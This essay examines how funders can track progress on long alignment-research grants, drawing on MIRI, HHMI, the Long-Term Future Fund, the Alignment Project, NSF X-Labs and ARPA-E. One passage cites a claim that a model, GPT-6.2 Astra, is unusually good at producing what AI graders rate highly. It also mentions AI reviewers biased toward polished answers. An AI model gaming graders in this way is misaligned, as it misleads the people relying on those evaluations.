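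MIRI acknowledged that donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting, and listed this among costs that would "probably be paid in full". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought going silent was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further grant from Open Philanthropy three months after MIRI announced that it would publish less of its work by default. A later addition brought the grant to $2,652,500. The page describes no new technical review. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against much as it had before. In 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750, so its support grew while MIRI was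 publishing less. Open Philanthropy may have seen more of the work in private, but a smaller donor without that access would have had to rely mostly on trust in the people.

The MIRI researchers' confidence in their work was a poor guide to its future. Soares wrote in 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and cited exciting new lines of inquiry and unexpected links between ideas. In a later strategy update, MIRI said it had focused on those research directions from 2017 to 2020, and made policy and communications its top priority. Researchers can sincerely believe they are close to a result and still be wrong, so a funder should treat their excitement as weak evidence of progress.

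A funder can still ask for evidence about secret research. It can name one or two outside experts whom the team trusts to read the work in confidence, much as Dewey and Christiano heard the logical induction result. It can also ask the team to leave dated predictions and results with a third party, who opens them when the grant ends. Both methods rely on very few readers, whose mistakes no one else can correct.

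### How reliably experts judge research

Baig and colleagues' dataset gives an idea of how far a funder can trust a reviewer. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals for experiments written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. Pairs of them then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

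Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Agreement is not the same as accuracy. If one proposal really is better, and each of two researchers picks it with probability *q* independently of the other, they agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

For this to equal 53%, *q* must be about 62%. If the researchers share some mistaken assumptions, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, so the true value of *q* would be lower.

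Discussion alone did not help. Baig and colleagues found 49% agreement afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion. It was 68% in those cases, which made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. Agreement rose to 83% when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but very few pairs met both conditions.

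The 77% figure for human experts comes from the 92 pairs that passed these filters. It measures how well experts do on clear cases, and a funder choosing between two plausible projects will usually face harder ones. Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal. This matches the schedule, which gave researchers 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for each batch of 15 proposals. A funder who pays for a week of an expert's time might do better, although Dewey's 100 hours on MIRI did not settle the matter.

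Some disagreements were easy to fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Letting reviewers talk to each other and to the team should reduce the easily fixed disagreements. For the more fundamental ones, a funder can ask each reviewer what result would change their mind, and pass the answer to the team as a possible experiment.

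Reviewers should also state how confident they are. A lukewarm verdict from an unsure reviewer carries almost no information, so the funder should not stop a project because of it.

### Using AI to read progress reports

AI models did worse than people on the same 92 pairs. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is barely better than chance. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

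AI does much better at crisp tasks, where it can check its work against a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, AI agents' best methods for reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. An AI system reading progress reports could similarly favour a team that answers every question on the form neatly over one that reports an awkward discovery the form didn't ask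 about. Showing the models examples of past preferences did not reliably help, and the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. An AI reader trained on a funder's past decisions may therefore repeat the funder's habits.

Good writing is also a weaker sign of progress than it used to be, because any grantee can now produce a fluent, well-organised report with AI, even after an unproductive year. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

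It is sensible for a funder to use AI for questions with checkable answers. For example, a model can list the predictions in last year's report that are missing from this year's, rerun the team's code, or find earlier work the team missed. If the team changes its research question, a person who knows the field should still judge whether the new one is better. AI companies seem to make a similar distinction for now. *rTaste* cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

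A funder that does use an AI score should not let renewal depend on it. Grantees could run drafts through a similar model and revise them until the score rose, without doing any more research. Some models may be especially good at helping with such revisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

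## Light reporting on long grants

Light reporting is the simplest way to hear about these signs of progress. The team sends the funder a short letter once or twice a year, and no payment depends on its contents. This suits grants of two years or more, where the funder can't expect to judge the results partway through.

### The letter

The grant agreement needs only a paragraph on reporting. On a fixed date, the team writes up to two pages on what changed its mind, what failed, and what it would now do differently. The table gives invented answers from the two mathematicians studying honest AI systems.

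| Question | Useful answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed your mind? | We thought our conditions would work for any system. We now think they fail if the system can remember earlier conversations, and we attach an example. | We are more confident than ever in our approach. |
| What failed? | Our second definition of honesty, after four months. A system can satisfy it by never answering. | Some parts took longer than we expected. |
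| What would you do differently now? | We would test each definition on a small system before trying to prove anything about it. | We would have liked more time and staff. |

A specialist could check or dispute the useful answers, while a team that had done nothing all year could write the empty ones. If the funder asks directly about failure, the team doesn't have to volunteer it.

The financial statement should be a separate document, so that a query about travel costs doesn't turn the letter into an audit. The funder may withhold a payment if either document doesn't arrive, but not because the research is going badly.

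A team should also be free to change its research question without asking, as long as it stays within the grant's broad subject and explains the change in its next letter. If researchers need permission, they may carry on with a plan they no longer believe in. Such changes are common. The science blog Nintil cites interviews with 21 holders of the Pioneer Award, a five-year NIH grant that backs people more than detailed plans. Seven had changed what they planned to research.

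Someone who knows the subject should answer the letter within a few weeks, ideally with a question, a reference or an introduction. If each letter takes half a day to write, two a year take a researcher one day, or under 0.5% of a 220-day working year. A funder with 40 such grants would receive 80 letters a year, and spending an hour on each would take about two working weeks.

### What alignment funders have asked for

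The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for speculative work on AI risk and other long-term problems, came close to this arrangement. Its grantees sent progress reports every six months. The fund also tried holding office hours where grantees could give updates or get advice. Its management was wary of reclaiming money over poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand what good progress meant. It was much readier to reclaim money that a grantee had spent on something other than the grant's purpose. Grantees who felt they had underperformed often contacted the fund themselves to change a grant's purpose or return the remaining money.

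The reports did have consequences, because the fund used them to assess later applications from the same people. Barnes explains that its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, asks grantees to fill in a short form about their impact after six months, and also uses the forms to help evaluate future applications. Grantees who plan to reapply therefore have less reason to be candid. A funder can disregard the reports when it assesses the next application, but it will then decide with less information.

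The six-monthly reports are now past practice, since the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of less than $43,000 each. Asking for much more than a short report would be hard to justify for grants that small. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) introduces its successor, which expects most of its grants to return little or nothing. The new fund promises to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, but the announcement sets no reporting terms for grantees.

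A funder whose staff don't also work in the field could pay a researcher for a few days a year to read and answer the letters. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the old fund's outgoing head writes that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of a field without many years of prior experience in it. The fund therefore relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations.

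### Why patience needs feedback

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives the main theoretical argument for long grants with few conditions. Its model has two periods, which we can treat as years. Each year, a worker can use a conventional method, try a new one or do nothing, and the year ends in success or failure.

Let *p* be the known chance that the conventional method succeeds in a year. The new method has a chance *q* of succeeding in its first year. If it does succeed, everyone becomes more optimistic about it, and its chance of succeeding again is *r*. Manso assumes that *q* < *p* < *r*, so the new method looks worse at the start but better after one success. To explore is to try the new method first, keep it if it works, and otherwise go back to the conventional one. Exploring produces more successes on average than using the conventional method twice if

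*q*(1 + *r* − *p*) > *p*.

For example, suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new one is equally likely to be useless or to be a good method that succeeds 90% of the time. Then *q* is 0.45, and *r* is 0.9 because a single success proves that the method is good. The conventional method produces 1.0 successes over two years, while exploring produces

0.45 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.13.

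Now suppose the funder stops every project that fails in its first year. A researcher who mainly wants to keep the grant will choose the conventional method, which fails 50% of the time, over the new one, which fails 55% of the time. The funder then gets only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes on average, although it saves the cost of the second year half the time.

Rewarding early success also favours the conventional method, which is more likely to earn a first-year bonus. A bonus for succeeding in both years favours the new method, which has a 40.5% chance of earning it, compared with 25% for the conventional one. In Manso's best contract for exploration, a worker who succeeds early and then fails earns less than one who fails early and then succeeds. If the new approach is radical enough, the contract includes a payment for early failure.

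A laboratory experiment that Manso ran with a colleague supports this. People whose pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded late success explored more and were more likely to discover a new business strategy than people on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom found a fixed wage best when important work goes unmeasured, but in this experiment everyone could see whether a strategy had worked. A funder who can recognise a breakthrough may therefore do well to promise a generous second grant for one.

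In the model, threatening to stop a grant discourages both idleness and exploration, so whether it helps depends on whether the researcher finds idleness or safe work more tempting. A grantmaker for speculative long-term projects had the impression that its grantees, including those whose projects failed, were overworked compared with people in similar jobs. If that is typical, the threat would add little effort and might push people towards safer work.

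Even with a patient funder, exploring is worthwhile only if the researcher finds out whether the new method worked. Manso considers a case where the funder can judge the first year's results but the worker can't. In the example, a worker who gets no feedback would average 0.9 successes by using the new method twice, 0.95 by using each method once, and 1.0 by using the conventional method twice, so the worker has no reason to explore. Feedback in the model carries no penalty and is used only to help the worker decide what to do next.

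An alignment theorist usually understands their own work better than the funder does, so useful feedback is more likely to come from an outside specialist. The specialist may know that another team has already tried the approach, or may find a flaw in a definition. A funder that pays for five years but never answers the grantee's letters provides the patience in Manso's scheme but not the feedback.

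The researcher must also believe the funder will stay patient. Manso suggests that an organisation's reputation can support promises it cannot write into a contract. A new funder has no such reputation, so it should put in writing the length of the grant and a promise not to end it early over disappointing results.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best-known test of these ideas comes from the life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research organisation, with similar scientists who had NIH grants. HHMI supported people for five years at a time and let them change direction. It often renewed their appointments, and when it didn't, it gave them two more years of support. HHMI investigators saw the first review as lax, and thought reviewers cared more about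 whether they had taken on uncertain new projects than about results. The usual NIH grant had more specific aims, and the money stopped at once if the agency did not renew it.

The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. Its main comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. A 2009 draft also compared the investigators with 92 holders of MERIT awards, which NIH gives to especially promising projects.

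HHMI tends to choose scientists who are already more successful, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the benefit of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from factors such as career age, degree, earlier NIH funding and highly cited papers from their own laboratory, and gave more weight to prize winners who closely resembled the people HHMI appointed. They then compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any fixed gap between the groups, but not one that was already widening.

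By the study's preferred estimates, HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. The flops are important evidence of greater risk-taking because better scientists with the same appetite for risk would be expected to have fewer. The investigators also started using newer keywords, changed keywords more often, and were cited in a wider range of journals.

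The gap was smaller when investigators were compared with the MERIT holders, who were a stronger group than the prize winners. According to MIT News, investigators in the draft study published three times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners, but only 50% more than the MERIT holders. They published about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT holders did.

### What else could explain the difference

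*Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, a paper on science philanthropy, cites this kind of comparison to support long, flexible awards. Nintil is more sceptical, mainly because HHMI may have picked people who would have done better anyway. The investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers on average as the prize winners before their appointments, and the ratio was 2.65 by the end of their careers. HHMI also interviewed candidates and could judge qualities that citation counts miss, and the statistical model of its choices explained only 16% of the variation.

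The blog compares this to choosing investment managers by their past returns. Some top performers are skilled, while others were lucky and fall back afterwards. The prize winners' output of top papers did fall after the date of the comparison. If more of them had been lucky beforehand, the gap would have opened even without HHMI, but HHMI would appear to have caused it.

The headline figure of 96% also depends on the method. It comes from the weighted estimate, which Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. Their simpler estimate is 43%. The evidence that investigators moved to newer topics is also weak, since the keywords were only about ten days (0.027 years) newer, and the simpler estimate of this difference was not statistically significant.

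Prestige could also explain the gap in citations, because scientists might cite a paper more readily if its author has a famous award. Azoulay tested this by looking at papers that investigators had published before HHMI appointed them. Citations to those papers rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment, so prestige probably explains little of the gap. It may still have helped by attracting talented students to HHMI laboratories.

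Money is harder to rule out as an explanation. Nintil puts HHMI support at about $1 million a year per investigator and the Pioneer Award at about $700,000. The average R01, NIH's standard research grant, is nearly half the size of the Pioneer Award. An evaluation of 35 Pioneers found that the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more total citations. But when 94 experts rated highly cited papers, they scored the Pioneers' work much higher than that of matched R01 holders. A funder hoping for one very valuable result should give more weight to the best papers than to the total, but the evaluation does not show how many of the best papers each type of grant produced per dollar.

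The two kinds of funding also differed in how long they lasted, how forgiving renewals were, whether they backed a person or a project, and how much time scientists had to spend on research. Azoulay and colleagues compared these terms as a package and did not vary the reporting alone, so their study cannot show that a shorter report leads to better research. The difference in grant length is also uncertain. The paper describes the typical R01 as lasting three years, but according to Nintil fewer than 10% are that short.

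Evidence on grant length alone is less encouraging. In a survey experiment, economists asked US research professors how they would change their work if they won a grant of a randomly chosen size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. The grants were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a long grant may not be enough to encourage risk-taking in someone who needs to find another job when it ends. Many alignment researchers work at nonprofits or on individual grants, without tenure.

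The study gives moderate support to HHMI's whole package of patience, freedom and generous funding for people with a strong record. A funder that shortens its forms but keeps one-year grants has little reason to expect the same results. Azoulay called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last" and did not conclude that NIH should copy HHMI.

### The cost of reports and applications

There is better evidence that scientists dislike the paperwork and restrictions of ordinary grants. Fast Grants, a programme that made quick awards for COVID-19 research, surveyed its recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and that 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

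The second figure supports giving researchers freedom to change direction, but only 81 recipients answered the question about unrestricted funding, and all had accepted money from a programme designed as an alternative to slow grants. Nobody checked whether the research they would have preferred was better. The first figure is about applications, not progress reports, so a funder may save researchers more time by offering one four-year grant instead of four one-year grants than by shortening the annual report it requires.

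Reporting itself has received less study. *The post-award effort of managing and reporting on funded research* (2023) reviewed 52 documents and the websites of 11 funders. It found that reporting takes considerable effort, some of which people saw as unnecessary, often because of inefficient systems for compliance, data and reporting. Only about half of the documents were research studies or reviews, and many of the rest were opinion pieces, blog posts or reports. The documents show what people find burdensome, but not how much good research the burden prevents.

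The review recommends that funders and universities connect their digital systems so that researchers don't enter the same information twice. It also notes calls for funders to explain why they want information and how they use it. A small funder can serve both aims with little effort by accepting a letter the team has already written for another funder and stating who will read it.

### Drift and silence

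A funder that requires little reporting may not notice when a project starts to drift. A team following a promising lead and a team that drops each problem when it gets difficult can both report a change of direction every six months. Whoever reads the third letter should therefore compare it with the first two. If questions keep disappearing without the team explaining what answered them or ruled them out, the funder should talk to the team.

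Another problem is that a team that stalls a month after sending an annual letter doesn't have to tell the funder for eleven months. If a letter doesn't arrive, the funder should phone within a couple of weeks. It can also let a team that ends its project early keep a few months' salary, so that the team has less to lose by reporting bad news. Manso's model supports severance pay for a similar reason, and HHMI's two extra years of support protect its investigators in the same way.

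Some researchers argue against patience. The blog Nintil discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping those that show little early promise. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects, and that scientists may propose slow, ambitious work only if they expect to have time to finish it.

### The case for asking more

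In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors argued that monitoring is often strictest where uncertainty is lowest, as with mosquito net distribution, and often missing where uncertainty is highest. The adviser considered AI governance the worst case. One grantee had presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success, and said only when pressed that governments had at least partly implemented just 20% of them. In a separate survey, 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Four of those 13 worked at leading AI companies.

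Under the proposed remedy, the funder and grantee agree in writing on a handful of outcomes before the money goes out, and the grantee gives each a probability. They score the predictions once a year, including the failures, which should take the grantee about half a day. For example, a climate advocacy group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a set of government loans and a 60% chance of keeping certain energy tax credits. The probabilities discourage boasting, and if a grantee is 95% sure of everything, the funder can ask whether its goals are ambitious enough. The adviser would still fund good work that missed every target.

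This partly answers the worry about distortion, because a missed prediction doesn't end the grant. But it works better for governance than for alignment theory, because governance grantees can predict whether a bill will pass, while theorists may not know in January what a useful result in December would look like. The adviser treats a refusal to agree on clear, ambitious indicators as a serious warning sign. That rule could penalise the most honest theorists and favour those willing to promise a number of papers. A funder could instead ask theorists to predict smaller things, such as whether a particular definition will survive six months of attempts to break it.

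A funder also learns very little from one grantee's score. Someone who makes five independent predictions at 20% each will see all five fail about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 33%), even if every probability was right. Forty such grantees would make 200 predictions. If their probabilities were accurate, about 40 predictions should come true, and the chance of fewer than 29 would be about 2%. The funder could use these pooled results to learn whether its grantees are overconfident as a group, without judging any of them on a bad year.

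## Milestone reporting and payment by milestone

A prediction becomes a milestone once money or the project's future depends on it. Some funders pay as long as the team reports on its milestones, while others pay only if it has hit them. The second arrangement is much riskier for a team whose research may well fail.

### How the Alignment Project pays its grantees

Applicants to the UK's Alignment Project draft milestones before they win funding. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows them up to 500 words for their deliverables and timeline, the same limit as for explaining the research problem. Assessors look for defined objectives and tangible outputs, but also for work that goes beyond incremental improvement. Shortlisted applicants then have four weeks to refine the plan with a Research Sponsor, an expert AISI assigns, before a separate panel assesses it.

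During those weeks AISI also decides how often it will monitor the project, based on the milestones and how much help the team needs from its sponsor. It supplies templates for the reports and may add check-in meetings. The monthly payments in arrears depend on these reports, though in exceptional cases AISI may make one payment in advance. When the project ends, the team sends a final report on its findings, deliverables and outcomes, and AISI assesses whether it has met all the agreed outcomes. AISI's *Grants* sets the same payment terms for the Challenge Fund, which makes smaller awards of up to £200,000, and asks grantees for updates against financial and non-financial measures.

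Read literally, these terms make payment depend on sending the report, not on hitting the milestone. A team would still be paid if it reported on time that its main lemma had failed. But AISI's guidance doesn't specify what happens after a missed milestone, and a cautious applicant may assume the worst. A funder who is willing to pay after a miss should add a sentence to the grant agreement saying so.

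Payment in arrears also means somebody else has to cover the costs first. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says the fund covers all eligible costs and pays the host organisation. A grant of £600,000 over two years comes to £25,000 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the month it covers, the host has to cover up to £50,000 at a time, or £75,000 if a report is a month late. A university can easily do that, but a nonprofit with three staff might have to delay hiring someone.

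The final check could do more harm than the monthly ones because it covers every agreed outcome. If a team promises five outcomes and has an independent 80% chance of achieving each, it has only a 33% chance of achieving them all (0.8<sup>5</sup>). With a 95% chance of achieving each, that rises to 77%. A team that hopes to apply again can work this out while writing its 500 words, and may leave out the ambitious outcome.

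A funder can reduce this pressure by deciding how much failure it expects. The Good Science Project argues that anyone running a science funding programme should choose a failure rate in advance, whether 10%, 50% or 90%, because the choice affects how much risk the programme takes. If all 60 teams in the Alignment Project's first round met every agreed outcome, AISI should suspect that they had promised too little.

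For speculative work, it seems better to finalise milestones after the winning team has been chosen, because a team that has already won has less reason to exaggerate what it can do by a given date. The *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* for Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), asks applicants for only a first version of their technical milestones. The winning team and ARIA's staff finalise them at the start of the project, and the team also files light quarterly reports on progress and costs.

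### Payment for completed work at NSF X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for results more directly through its X-Labs programme. In May 2026 it announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for independent research teams, starting with scientific instruments and quantum components, and it added three more topics in September. A full-sized lab will receive between $10 million and $50 million a year. If the money is spread evenly, at $150 million a year, the programme could support between three and fifteen such labs at once.

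A team first gets up to $1.5 million for a nine-month planning stage called Phase 0. NSF then decides which teams enter Phase 1, which lasts two to three years, and selects again before Phase 2. In its slides for applicants, NSF (2026) defines a milestone as a checkpoint that a team must satisfy and document before NSF releases the payment. Each milestone has a task, a deliverable, a price and "exit criteria", which are measurable tests of whether the work is complete. Under the solicitation, NSF pays an invoice only after the team has completed and documented the work and NSF has accepted it.

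| | Alignment Project | NSF X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of award | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $1.5 million for Phase 0, then $10 million to $50 million a year |
| When the parties set milestones | Before the final funding decision | Before each phase, with the team drafting them during the previous one |
| What releases a payment | A milestone-based report | Completed work that NSF has accepted |
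| How milestones change | The guidance gives no procedure | The team can ask to renegotiate during a phase |
| Main judgement of results | A final report, which AISI compares with all the agreed outcomes | Go/no-go selections before Phase 1 and Phase 2 |

Paying only for completed work moves the risk of failure from the funder to the team. Suppose a milestone costs $100,000 to attempt, and the team can choose an ambitious version with a 40% chance of success or a safe version with a 95% chance. If the funder pays $100,000 on completion, the team loses an average of $60,000 on the ambitious version and $5,000 on the safe one. The funder would have to offer $250,000 for the ambitious version for the team to break even on average, and a team without reserves might still not attempt it.

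NSF has tried to soften this by encouraging ambitious milestones, letting teams renegotiate them, and promising to reward transformative progress "even if not all milestones are achieved". It is unclear how that promise fits with paying only for completed milestones. A team that misses one may lose the payment but still have a good chance of entering the next phase, which is worth far more.

The first payments depend little on scientific results. In Phase 0, NSF requires every team to hold a kickoff meeting, write plans for data, intellectual property, research security and governance, and draft milestones and three sizes of budget for Phase 1. A competent team could do all of this without learning anything about quantum components, so these milestones don't show scientific progress. They are still reasonable conditions for payment because the team controls whether it meets them. An alignment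 funder could pay for setting up a legal entity or a computing cluster on completion, and pay researchers' salaries on fixed dates.

Teams also need to know how the funder will make the larger decisions. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, reported that three weeks before proposals on the quantum topic were due, NSF had not written its criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams. An official said that Phase 0 teams would get the criteria but did not say when. NSF wanted to leave room for negotiation, which suits uncertain research. But a team that doesn't know how the funder will judge it has to prepare for every plausible test, and much of that preparation will be wasted.

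### The dispute over X-Labs

Pierre Azoulay, who led the study of Howard Hughes investigators, criticised X-Labs in an essay in *Science*. *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, a reply from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the essay as a careful case for doubting that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs. If that description is right, he objects more to government funding than to milestones.

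*Funding Breakthrough Research*, an earlier paper by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), suggests why the two might be connected. It studies agencies modelled on DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, and points out that politicians have to decide whether to continue a programme before anyone can measure how often it produces one-in-a-thousand ideas. Suppose X-Labs supports 15 labs, each with an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough. Even if NSF runs the programme perfectly, there is a 46% chance of no breakthroughs (0.95<sup>15</sup>). Officials who have to defend the budget in the meantime will want something to show, and completed milestones are the obvious choice.

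FAS replies that X-Labs uses only about 2% of NSF's research budget, so it adds variety without replacing ordinary grants. It also argues that the US government has often expanded ideas philanthropists tried first. In 2003, Paul Allen put $100 million into an institute whose team mapped gene expression in the mouse brain, and later federal projects relied on that work. More recently, donors have paid for ten "focused research organizations", independent teams that each work on one problem for a limited time. FAS credits such teams with cutting the cost of measuring proteins 27-fold. The reply's author helped promote them in 2020, so this is an advocate's account of their record.

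FAS also cites Azoulay's own finding that Howard Hughes funding produced novel research. That finding supports giving teams freedom and stability, but it is a weak precedent for milestone payments because Howard Hughes did not use them. The other examples, a brain atlas and a cheaper instrument, fit better because partial progress is visible, so the funder and the team can agree on sensible stages. An early proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, proposed 20 labs for basic science. In its version, NSF asks for technologies that other people can build on, which are easier to divide into stages.

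Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* quotes another critic, former NSF director Neal Lane, who fears that the programme will come at the expense of basic research. FAS says X-Labs will draw only on the budget of the NSF directorate that runs it. No results are available yet to settle these questions. NSF planned to start Phase 0 in December 2026 and begin its first go/no-go selection in July 2027.

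### ARPA-E's record

The best evidence of what happens after a funder sets milestones comes from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that funds risky energy technology and borrows many of its methods from DARPA. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) drew on the agency's internal records through 2015. The average award was $2.3 million, and projects initially ran for six months to four years. Before work began, each team agreed on technical milestones with a programme director, a member of the agency's technical staff who could choose, change and stop projects.

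Every quarter the team reported and met the director, who rated the project green, yellow or red. Green meant that it was on track. Yellow meant that it had missed milestones but could recover. Red meant that it had missed a go/no-go milestone, which a project must meet to continue, and might not recover. Directors rated 55% of quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. While 61% of projects never had a red quarter, only 9% were green throughout, so nearly every project fell behind its plan at some point.

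At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in a quarter or more of their reporting periods. Plans probably changed more often than these figures show, because the agency's database did not record changes to a milestone's target or due date. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might then lower its target, postpone it or drop it. When a team hit one, the director might ask whether it had been too easy and make later ones harder. The average project ended up with an extra $200,000 and six more months.

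ARPA-E rarely stopped a project. According to the National Academies, it ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or 5.7%. The total is puzzling because elsewhere in the same assessment they count only 234 projects as complete by the end of 2015. If all 25 were among those 234, the rate would be nearly 11%, which is still low for an agency whose job is to take risks.

The assessment also shows how ratings moved from one quarter to the next:

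| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The table suggests that it would be a mistake to stop every project that is red for two quarters in a row. Of 100 projects that have just turned red, 34 would leave red by the next quarter, and the rule would stop the other 66. If the chance of leaving red stayed at 34% per quarter, 22 of those 66 would have left red one quarter later and another 15 the quarter after that. The rule would therefore end 37 projects that would have left red within the next two quarters, more than half of those it stopped.

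ARPA-E had no such rule, and some of its projects recovered after several red quarters and ran to full term. The National Academies point out that the cause might simply be a lead researcher's illness or family emergency. A director who isn't bound by a fixed rule can take that into account.

These figures probably overstate how often red projects recover. The table has no entry for projects that ended, so it presumably leaves out the 22 projects, of the 25 terminated, that were red when ARPA-E stopped them. As a rough estimate, if the average project lasted ten quarters, 440 projects would have had about 308 red quarters, 22 of which would have ended in termination. Counting those 22 as failures to recover lowers the share that left red from 34% to about 32%, or to 29% if there were only 234 projects. The table probably also omits projects that were still red at their planned end. The chance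 of recovery may also fall the longer a project stays red, which the table cannot show.

Leaving red also fell well short of success, since most projects that left it went only to yellow. The director both set the rating and negotiated changes to milestones, so a project's colour could improve because the director had made its milestones easier. The National Academies could not tell how often this happened, because ARPA-E didn't systematically record why it changed a milestone.

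Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, studied how ARPA-E staff used their power to stop, shrink or extend projects. Staff changed projects frequently, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than strong performance. Projects whose time or money they cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can reduce risk across a group of projects and make public research funding more productive.

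Because the comparison is with projects of similar final size, having less money does not by itself explain why the cut projects did worse. Directors may have spotted the weaker projects, or the cuts may have hurt projects that had planned and bought equipment for a larger project. Short-term outputs are also a poor guide to the rare success that would justify the whole programme. A funder of high-variance projects may be wrong to copy ARPA-E's habit of reacting mainly to trouble. It could gain more by finding the project that has unexpectedly solved its first problem and offering it another researcher.

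All this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Goldstein and Kearney analysed the agency's data as consultants to the National Academies, and Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee. All four then co-wrote the 2018 paper.

### How far energy hardware resembles alignment theory

Energy and alignment funders both back work that industry is unlikely to pay for, expect failures, and may find out halfway through a project that they chose the wrong target. ARPA-E's practice of asking what a team has learned, rather than recording whether it met a milestone, would be useful in either field.

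The main difference is in measurement. A team building a battery can promise a certain storage capacity and then measure it, so a red rating largely reflects how the battery performed. For a theory of honest AI systems, a red rating would mostly be the director's opinion, and Baig and colleagues found that experts' opinions of safety research often conflict. If ratings are that noisy, projects will move in and out of red even when the research hasn't changed, and a rule that depends on colours will be even less reliable than it would be at ARPA-E.

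Partial results are also more useful in some projects than in others. A battery that reaches 80% of its target may still be useful, and it shows that the team is getting closer. A gap in a proof may take an afternoon to fix or may be impossible to fix, so a funder learns little from a theorist's report that the proof is 80% done.

Azoulay and colleagues (2018) argue that the DARPA approach suits research with a clear mission on technologies at the start of an S-curve, where performance tends to improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Alignment research has a mission, but most of its theory has no agreed measure of performance, so there is no curve to plot. Experimental work with a numerical target is closer to energy research, and building tools and datasets is closer still.

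Even for energy, the record shows how ARPA-E managed its projects but not whether its milestones led to better technology. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the agency had yet to produce a success on the scale of DARPA's. An alignment funder can reasonably borrow ARPA-E's willingness to change milestones and its reluctance to stop projects by rule. But the funder has no reason to expect that 34% of its own struggling projects will recover by the next quarter, or that stopping about 6% of them is right.

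### Writing milestones for uncertain work

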